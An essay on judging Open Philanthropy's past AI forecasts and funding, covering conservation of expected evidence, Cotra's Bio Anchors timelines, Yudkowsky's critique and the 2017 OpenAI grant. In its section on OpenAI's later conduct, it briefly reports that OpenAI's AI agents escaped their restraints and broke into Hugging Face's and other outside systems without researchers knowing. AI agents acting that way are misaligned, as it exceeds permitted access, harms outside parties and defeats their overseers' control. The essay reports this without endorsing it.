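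Finally, the forecasts must concern something that the decision depended on. Cotra and Wildeford's forecasts of AI progress in 2025, which Matthews praises, are good evidence of how well they understand the speed of progress. The forecasts would support trusting their judgement about a grant that made sense only if powerful AI was coming soon. They are much weaker evidence of how well the two can judge whether training on human feedback makes a system safe, or whether a company's leaders will keep their promises.

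## Whether the beliefs behind a decision were reasonable at the time

A decision can follow sensibly from an unreasonable belief. A funder that is sure powerful AI is 40 years away has good reason to spend slowly, but a reviewer can still ask how it came to be so sure. A forecasting record helps answer this only once enough of the forecasts have resolved, and most of the important ones about AI risk have not. Changes in someone's credences over time also provide evidence, because probability theory limits how a reasonable person can expect to change their mind.

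### What a reasonable person can expect to believe later

A rational credence equals the average of the credences the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each of them is. This rule, known as conservation of expected evidence, comes from splitting a probability into cases. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

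A person's credence today should be the average of the credences they would have after learning new evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In an example from Joe Carlsmith, someone thinks a future AI model is 80% likely to be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today they should put it at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They can reasonably predict that their credence will probably rise, because the likely rise of 8 points balances the unlikely fall of 32 (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32).

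Carlsmith derives strict limits from the rule. Suppose a person's credence is p, and there is a chance q that it will one day be at least k times as large. Those cases contribute at least q × k × p to their average future credence. The other cases contribute at least zero, and the whole average has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/k. A reasonable person should therefore never think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% should be at least 90% confident that they will never put it at 10%. The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who gives humanity a 0.01% chance of survival should think they are at most 1% likely to ever raise this to 1%.

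A similar limit applies to single pieces of evidence. If a person expected to see E with probability P(E), seeing it should multiply their credence in any claim by at most 1/P(E). Someone who was 80% sure that the next model would be as good as it turned out to be should raise their credence in doom by at most a quarter of its previous value. Carlsmith thinks he broke this limit. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying the new ones still made him more worried, because he had believed the forecast without quite feeling that it was real. He compares this to soldiers who know before they leave that the trenches will be horrible and are still shocked when they get there.

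The rule also limits how often a credence is likely to swing back and forth. The chance of a rise from 20% to 30% is at most 20/30, or 2/3. The chance of a fall from 30% back to 20% is at most 70/80, or 7/8, because the credence in the opposite claim rises from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. If someone's estimate of doom repeatedly swings with their mood, they are probably not responding to evidence.

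### Growing more worried before growing less

A person with reasonable beliefs can expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river, and its passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so the passenger starts with an 8% credence in dying. There is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the credence rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign appears and the credence falls to zero. If there is a waterfall, it will probably turn out to be too small to kill the passenger, and the worry will vanish.

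The passenger therefore expects to become more afraid of something that probably won't happen. This is reasonable because the passenger learns whether there is a waterfall before learning how big it is. Many people similarly think that someone will probably build very powerful AI systems, that these will probably be safe, and that it will be hard to tell whether they are safe until late. Each year of continued progress should make them a little more worried. But the passenger's fear can only rise from 8% to 10% in this way, so someone who reaches 50% on seeing no sign must have learned something else or made a mistake earlier.

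Worry can also persist because a risk is hard to study. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, considers risks that people at first think have about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If they came to understand such a risk much better, there would be about a 90% chance that they would end up less worried. They therefore tend to stop worrying about the risks they can analyse and stay worried about the ones they can't. An organisation that worried most about the risks it understood least did not necessarily reason badly.

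### What a change of mind shows about the earlier belief

Noosphere89's credence in doom fell from 80% to at most 10%, so their credence in avoiding doom rose from 20% to at least 90%. Someone whose credence is 20% should give it at most a 20/90 chance (about 22%) of rising that far. Such a rise is surprising, but about as surprising as rolling a particular number on a die. If many people hold reasonable views about AI risk, some of them will change their minds this much.

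Carlsmith's own estimate is easier to fault. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if such AI exists. He soon realised that if he were facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. If he expected to put the risk at 30% once such machines existed, for example, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 30%, or about 20%. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon afterwards.

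The doubling alone would prove little, since the rule allows up to a 50% chance of it. The original 5% is harder to defend because Carlsmith could have worked out in 2021 that it was lower than the average of his own likely future views. A large update therefore doesn't by itself show that the earlier belief was unreasonable, but an update does if the person could have predicted that their view would move that way on average, after allowing for less likely but larger moves the other way.

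This test doesn't apply to people who have reason to distrust their later judgement. Someone afraid of flying who knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane shouldn't raise their estimate before boarding. The test also concerns only what a person should expect given their own evidence. A critic who correctly predicted the direction of someone else's update may have known more. To show that the belief was unreasonable, the critic must also show that the other person had the same evidence or could easily have found it.

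### Yudkowsky's case against Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to tell him if he was being unfair to Open Philanthropy. He wrote that people often asked him in private what he thought of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about giving answers nobody had had a chance to rebut. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had used bad reasoning to conclude that AGI was probably at least 30 years away, and that AI far more capable than people had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He thought these beliefs had controlled the funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

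Yudkowsky's main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, with a median date of about 2050, and Carlsmith's 5%. He accused Carlsmith of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", his name for dividing a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both reports were representative, and that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

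He set a demanding standard for contrary evidence. He knew that the staff tolerated disagreement and invited dissenters to give talks, but he wanted examples of people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk controlling a lot of money, or of Open Philanthropy putting its reputation behind their views, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Later opinions didn't count, because he thought ChatGPT had changed which beliefs were respectable. Statements that there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 didn't persuade him either. He compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who concedes a 10% chance that it will go down within a week.

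Several replies disputed that Oxford had held the first belief. One person had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre there. Their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with an overall median of 2034. Others recalled that some of Open Philanthropy's close advisers expected AGI within 10 to 20 years. According to another reply, two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously in a private talk in 2018. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that openness would persuade others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

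Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. In 2023, her colleague Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model with a median of 2043. Someone who had worked on the extended version reported that its basic argument existed by December 2021.

Open Philanthropy's public statements fit Yudkowsky's account better. When Cotra released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she wrote that its conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". But in the rules of an essay contest it announced in March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) described its published work on AI, including Cotra's and Carlsmith's, as broadly representing the judges' views. The judges' credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so every judge's median date was later than 2043. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe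 if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, which works out at about 8% if the relevant kind of AI exists, was near the low end of that range.

Yudkowsky complains that the beliefs were false, that they were unreasonable when people held them, and that they did harm. Each charge needs different evidence.

### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI forecasting, explained her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and how much computation it would take to train a neural network that performed as much, using the methods of 2020. She then worked out when someone could afford that training.

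Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, because the link between brains and AI training is so uncertain. One was the total computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared the assumptions in Bio Anchors with what happened between 2020 and 2025, drawing on John Crox's review of Davidson's model. The figures show how much each quantity grows per year. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it.

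| | Assumed in the forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation available for training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Small differences in a yearly multiple matter a great deal because they compound. Alexander put the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at a factor of about a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 22 years, by 2042, while 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

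Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She thought progress on a broader task would be slower, so she assumed halving times of two to three and a half years. Algorithmic efficiency actually grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, which means the computation needed halved every seven or eight months.

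### Whether the beliefs were false

The evidence so far counts against the late dates but does not refute them. A median of 2050 means transformative AI is as likely to arrive after that year as before it, so arrival in 2035 would be compatible with that forecast. By December 2026, nobody had built AI that multiplied economic growth tenfold. One person who replied to Yudkowsky still had a median of about 2045 for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and thought people were wrongly judging Cotra's forecast as if it were about AGI.

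| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers: median of 2034 for AGI | 2017 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: even-odds bet that AI kills everyone by 1 January 2030 | 2017 | Open, with three years left |
| Cotra: transformative AI as likely as not by about 2050 | 2020 | Open, but probably too late |
| Cotra: a $1 billion training run by 2025 | 2020 | Roughly right about the growth in spending |
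| Superforecasters: largest training run costs $35 million in 2024 | 2022 | Far too low |
| Yudkowsky: children conceived now "may have a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten | 2022 | Open until about September 2028 |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Those in the table took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. They also expected the largest training run to cost only $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's forecast of the speed of investment was far closer than theirs.

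Yudkowsky objected that he had never given a timeline. He had told Cotra that nobody knew the date, but that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He thought it was better to say "I don't know" than a lot of wrong things. His critics answered that the bet and the remark about kindergarten give a strong impression that he expected AGI before 2030, and that he had argued much harder against late dates than against very early ones. If AGI takes until 2040, Cotra's revised median will have been right and Yudkowsky's hints will look as bad as her first report does now. Other early predictions will soon be tested, including Anthropic's that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist by early 2027.

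Yudkowsky made a better forecast than Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, on at least one question that has resolved. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by two to one, though both men had thought it unlikely.

The estimates of risk are much harder to check. No AI system has yet been able to destroy humanity, so humanity's survival so far fits Carlsmith's 5%, the most worried contest judge's 50% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty equally well. People who call the 5% false are comparing it with their own current view.

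### Whether the beliefs were unreasonable in 2020

Yudkowsky made his case against Cotra's method in December 2021, so his objection doesn't depend on hindsight. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is almost useless for predicting how much an AI developer will need, because brains and AI work so differently. He also noted that earlier estimates of this kind had usually put advanced AI about 30 years away. Alexander paraphrased him as saying that somebody will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world, and that it will still be 30 years, a thought quoted in the wiki entry *Bio Anchors*.

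The evolutionary anchor is the strongest evidence for this objection. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), over 90% of its computation came from nematodes (tiny worms). What worms compute has no obvious bearing on how much computation it takes to build an AI, and the essay argues that anyone who got this result should have distrusted the process behind it. Rough estimates often work well because their errors partly cancel. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But errors cancel this way only if each guess has some connection with the truth.

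Alexander had already argued that the strange anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled, and using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist who predicts 2.5% growth after giving serious weight to both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The extremes might cancel, but the economist's employer would still worry about the rest of the forecast. This was a fair reason for suspicion in 2020, but it is weaker now because people have since checked the other parts of Cotra's model separately, and most have held up.

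Changing one or two inputs brings the model's date to around 2030, and Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound. But nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right, only that it matches what many well-informed people now believe. And if a model can produce almost any date, getting a popular one by adjusting it is little evidence that the method works. Yudkowsky made this point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had called Cotra's report the best thing written about AI timelines. Kokotajlo had changed its inputs to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part.

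Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but it is less clear that he was right about why, which makes the result weaker evidence for his method. He expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI before her projections could come true. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, and that timelines shortened because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander's critic counts test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer, as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier models in the series had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors.

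Cotra's assumption about algorithms is more open to a charge of carelessness than the worms. She openly said that she had done "very little research" into it and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many readers to choose a different figure. But she could have discovered in 2020 that the model's answer was very sensitive to this input by varying it. Her model gave a less than 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimates. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than it assumed.

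More care would have removed only part of the error. If Cotra had used the image-recognition study's 16-month halving time unadjusted, effective compute in her projection would have grown about 4.7 times a year and taken 18 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, instead of 22. At the actual pace, it would take 12. The research showing that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones came later. A more careful report would probably have had a somewhat earlier median and put much more weight on the 2030s, but nothing available in 2020 would have required a median of 2030.

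Some people think Cotra shouldn't have published a median date. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* once had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. The commenter's report therefore explained why no estimate would be useful and described how to respond to different scenarios. One of Cotra's defenders agreed that the argument from biology was "kind of crazy" in absolute terms, but replied that funders have to act on something, and that even a weak argument can reasonably move people a long way when they start with only vague opinions. A sceptic answered that weak arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050.

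The superforecasters' mistakes help Open Philanthropy's case, since people with excellent records and no stake in its grants made forecasts two years after Cotra's that were further off than hers. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters might have learned what kind of disagreement a large funder would welcome. But Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, and forecasters who wanted to please it by agreeing with its published views would have predicted much faster progress than they did. Still, a common mistake can be unreasonable. Superforecasters are good at weighing many kinds of evidence quickly, but few of them had studied AI as closely as Open Philanthropy's staff.

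#### The essay contest

Yudkowsky's most specific evidence of bias is a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that would inform its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Two-thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions and six winners.

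One of the two first-prize essays argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other disputed that evolution gives reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities. The other four winning essays also argued for less worry about catastrophe, including one that put the probability of deceptive alignment below 1%. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the organisers of the superforecasters' tournament for what it considered the best recent challenge to its views. A reader listed Hobbhahn's argument for shorter timelines among the notable entries, but it did not win a prize.

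The chance of all six winners arguing for less worry depends on how the good entries divided, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 135 entries. The chance would be 1 in 64 if each winner had been equally likely to argue for more or less worry, and 26% if 80% of the good entries argued for less. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and told a reader that the winners had not changed the judges' views much. He found it unsurprising that the best challenges came from people less worried than the judges.

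That last remark is a little awkward given conservation of expected evidence, because judges who expected the best arguments to make them less worried on balance should already have been less worried. There is no inconsistency if they expected those essays to be interesting but unpersuasive, which fits what Schukraft said about their effect. The contest is therefore better evidence about which disagreements the judges enjoyed reading than about how they formed their beliefs. It also took place after ChatGPT's release, so by Yudkowsky's rule it shows little about the years he was asking about.

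A comment on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives a possible explanation for such a bias, arguing that any bureaucracy can get a sincere person to write a long report, with graphs and equations, whose conclusion the bureaucracy doesn't find shocking. Yudkowsky likewise blamed the people who chose and encouraged Cotra more than Cotra herself. He accepted that everyone was sincere, but thought there were "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error". Early drafts could test this explanation. If staff had repeatedly adjusted the inputs whenever the AGI date came out too early, that would be strong evidence that the beliefs were unreasonable, whatever year AGI arrives.

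On the evidence available, Cotra's report seems overconfident and careless about one important input, but not absurd for its time. She moved her estimate to 2040 within two years, which suggests that she was responding to evidence. The case against Carlsmith's 5% estimate of risk is stronger, because he has since explained how he could have seen in 2021 that it was too low.

### Whether the beliefs did harm

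Beliefs about timelines affect the world only through what people do because of them. One person familiar with the staff's thinking replied to Yudkowsky that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at futures with timelines shorter than 30 years and a risk above 10%. Many staff thought they could do more good in those futures. Another pointed out that around 2016–2020, when nearly everyone else was ignoring the possibility of AGI within two decades, Open Philanthropy put a lot of effort into preparing for it.

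A funder whose median estimate for AI's arrival is 2050 can consistently focus on the chance that it arrives much sooner. Suppose the funder gives a 20% chance to AI arriving within 15 years, and that a grant made now does ten times as much good if it does. The early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected good and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so 71% of the grant's value comes from early arrival. If the funder raises the 20% to 50%, that share rises to 91%. The best projects would probably be much the same, but the expected value of each grant nearly doubles, from 2.8 to 5.5 units, so the funder should have been willing to spend more and sooner. Any harm from overly long timelines would therefore come mainly from Open Philanthropy spending too slowly, and less from its choice of what to fund.

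Yudkowsky was not persuaded that the money had been well directed. He wrote that when officials who think the danger is remote offer to pay for papers about it just in case, the papers they get tend to do more harm than good. A respondent who knew the staff called this a poor description of their attitudes. Neither gave examples of particular grants, which would be needed to resolve the disagreement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* similarly says that the Bio Anchors report probably made effective altruists' policies worse, but it doesn't name a policy.

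Publishing the report may also have shortened other people's timelines. In 2020 some effective altruists expected AGI even later than Cotra did, and one commenter credited her with moving their estimates in the right direction. Kokotajlo regards his later work on short timelines as building on hers, though Habryka thinks he gives her too much credit. Without the report, many of its readers would probably have expected AGI later or had no date in mind.

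Yudkowsky's pessimism makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy's beliefs did harm. He wrote that humanity's prospects had started at "Dead" and stayed there through everything that MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's beliefs barely changed the probability of catastrophe, however bad the reasoning behind them. Someone who thinks there was a real chance of success has more reason to blame the organisation for wasting it.

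A report from 2020 can't have influenced earlier decisions, such as the 2017 grant to OpenAI, although its author's colleagues may already have held similar beliefs. Open Philanthropy's internal records could show which proposals staff rejected, delayed or reduced before November 2022 because they expected AI to arrive late. The records would also show whether anyone with shorter timelines had the authority to overrule those staff, which is what Yudkowsky asked.

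## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a good case for applying all these distinctions together, because the funder published its reasons at the time, some of the people involved have since described what they think the grant did, and critics have explained why they consider it a mistake.

### The terms and the stated case

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, study of the policy problems AI might raise, and good basic research. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and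 Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response.

The board seat mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that aimed to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, make safety research more respectable across the industry and learn enough about the field to choose better grants.

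Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than its other grants on AI risk. Open Philanthropy explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing the risk. It also considered plans for more than ten years ahead so unreliable that it preferred being well placed to react to events over backing any particular research project. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

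Open Philanthropy recorded one past disagreement with OpenAI, which had stressed distributing AI widely when it launched. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risk or increase it, for example if keeping some breakthroughs secret turned out to be important. OpenAI had since moved closer to this view, though Open Philanthropy expected that other disagreements could arise. Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether its money might speed up AI or whether OpenAI might start to seek profit, two dangers that critics now stress. Its staff may still have considered them, since it also wrote that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be prohibitively difficult.

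It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were relevant to the decision because Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates based largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not state whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves.

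### How OpenAI changed

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped profit. The nonprofit kept control, but its own spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

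On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI*. Four of the six directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, supported the dismissal. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. In May 2024 Sutskever resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team he had helped to lead, which worked on aligning future systems. That month journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

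In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26% stake, which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at about $130 billion.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in February 2018, sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its original mission. At the trial in spring 2026, his lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, Toner and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). McCauley described a culture of lying at the company and testified that the directors had not been confident they knew enough to make good decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in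 Musk OpenAI feud*. Musk lost the case. OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Critics gained new evidence about OpenAI's conduct in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that this was one of several incidents in which agents escaped their restraints and entered outside computers without OpenAI's researchers knowing. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy's successor funds, investigated the breach.

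In September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thought that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly about a board seat nine years earlier.

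### The dispute of 2024

The resignations and the news about the agreements prompted Fowler to argue on LessWrong, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, that the grant had been a terrible decision. Fowler started from the premise that OpenAI was, increasingly clearly, failing to put safety ahead of capabilities. Few people in the discussion disputed this, and the incidents of 2026 have made it easier to defend.

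Fowler then claimed that this was the default outcome, because people and companies seldom turn down huge profits and power. On this view, a funder should distrust noble promises that nobody can enforce and that will be lucrative to break. The remaining premise was about accountability, and from it Fowler concluded that those responsible for the grant should lose their influence over AI safety.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that "OpenAI is bad" is not enough to establish that the grant was bad. Open Philanthropy had paid mainly for influence, and a badly behaved company might have behaved worse without it. Shlegeris thought that Fowler needed a stronger claim, that the grant was so obviously bad ex ante that everyone should think much less of the people who made it. Fowler accepted this as an accurate summary. Shlegeris found the form of the argument reasonable but did not think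 Fowler had come close to proving the claim. (Shlegeris's own organisation depends on the same funder, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.)

One of Fowler's reasons was that the grant seemed to have had little effect on governance, since the board could not remove Altman. Fowler also argued that it had let OpenAI look more safety-minded than it was, led people to take jobs there, and directly funded an organisation that was trying to build AGI. Fowler added that Open Philanthropy had taken seriously the idea of making AGI open to everyone, but largely withdrew this point when another reader suggested that its wording was a polite way of disagreeing. The same $30 million could have funded a small alignment organisation such as MIRI for four to ten years.

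Most of these reasons concern the grant's effects, so they support an ex ante verdict only if Open Philanthropy could have predicted those effects in 2017. Fowler's case therefore depends heavily on the premise about the default outcome. One reader objected that OpenAI was not a for-profit company at the time, and others answered that nonprofits can pursue wealth and power too. Even if the premise is true, it is partly an argument for the grant. A safety-minded director could do a lot of good on the board of a company that is likely to behave badly if left alone, as long as the director has a reasonable chance of changing its behaviour.

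Shlegeris pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, bettors in prediction markets thought it plausible that he would stay out. If he had, people who favoured the dismissal would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler moved slightly towards this view but thought that Open Philanthropy had known much more than the average bettor because of its close relationship with OpenAI.

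The odds are better evidence than the result, but they date from 2023, so a funder in 2017 could not have consulted them. They also concern only the board's power to dismiss a chief executive. McCauley's testimony suggests that the directors lacked reliable information about the company, which they needed just as much as that power.

Other participants thought the mistake came after the grant. One thought that $30 million for a seat on the board of what became the leading AI company still didn't look like such a bad decision, and that losing the seat had destroyed the grant's value. Wei Dai thought that if Open Philanthropy wanted influence from the inside, it had done a terrible job of pursuing it. He noted that when someone asked Karnofsky in 2022 about agreements not to criticise OpenAI, Karnofsky answered that he had not signed one and didn't know whether the company used them. Dai thought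 Karnofsky could have asked his contacts there. Another commenter thought the grant had probably done net harm but had been a great idea given what was known at the time.

Karnofsky gave his own view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, before the board crisis. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had made the world worse. He guessed that if OpenAI had never existed, a similar company that cared less about the risks would have taken its place. He also thought the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in the company's early decisions.

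He also said that a funder should not enter a field on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be wrong. But if it has looked hard for the downsides and still expects more good than harm, he thought it should usually go ahead. Neither OpenAI's later conduct nor Altman's return can show by itself that the grant did not meet this standard.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He acknowledged that he was not neutral.

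### What Open Philanthropy knew, and could have found out

In March 2017, it would have been hard to predict that OpenAI would become so valuable or that its staff would overrule its board. The general danger was easier to see, because OpenAI openly planned to build very powerful AI, such AI would obviously be worth a lot of money, and a single director cannot outvote a board.

One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that the best evidence of a predictable outcome would be people who had predicted it. Another claimed to have argued publicly since 2018 that seeking influence inside AI companies would fail because of their incentives. That was early, but still a year after the grant, and one early critic does not show that the conclusion was obvious.

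Open Philanthropy could also have asked how long OpenAI would remain an ordinary nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported from the trial that OpenAI's founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary in 2017. Under one plan, Musk would have held a majority interest and appointed four of the 12 board members. A careful funder might have learned of these talks if they began before March. If they began later, Karnofsky was already a director and could have objected.

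The evidence doesn't support Fowler's claim that the grant was obviously a bad decision at the time. Open Philanthropy identified one of the two laboratories that would matter most when few other funders were paying attention, and it had a coherent reason for wanting a board seat there. Two narrower criticisms are better supported. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant doesn't estimate, even roughly, how much the money might speed up AI. It also relied on advisers to choose a laboratory when two of its advisers worked at one of the candidates. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but given those ties, it should have explained how it had checked the advice.

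### What the money changed

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year, nearly a third of what it spent in 2017 and about a fifth of what it spent in 2018. Fowler cited a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million that year. The grant's effect depends on whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

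Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's two main funders, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz was essentially certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors before 2019. Altman had presented the grant as an invitation to join in and had not seemed to need it. Moskovitz hoped the grant had slowed AI down.

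A critic in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* answered that frontier research is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra attempts. The critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of an impressive model. A laboratory with $100 million would then have a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million would raise this to 73%. But a laboratory that already has $1 billion is almost certain to succeed, so the extra $30 million adds almost nothing to its chances.

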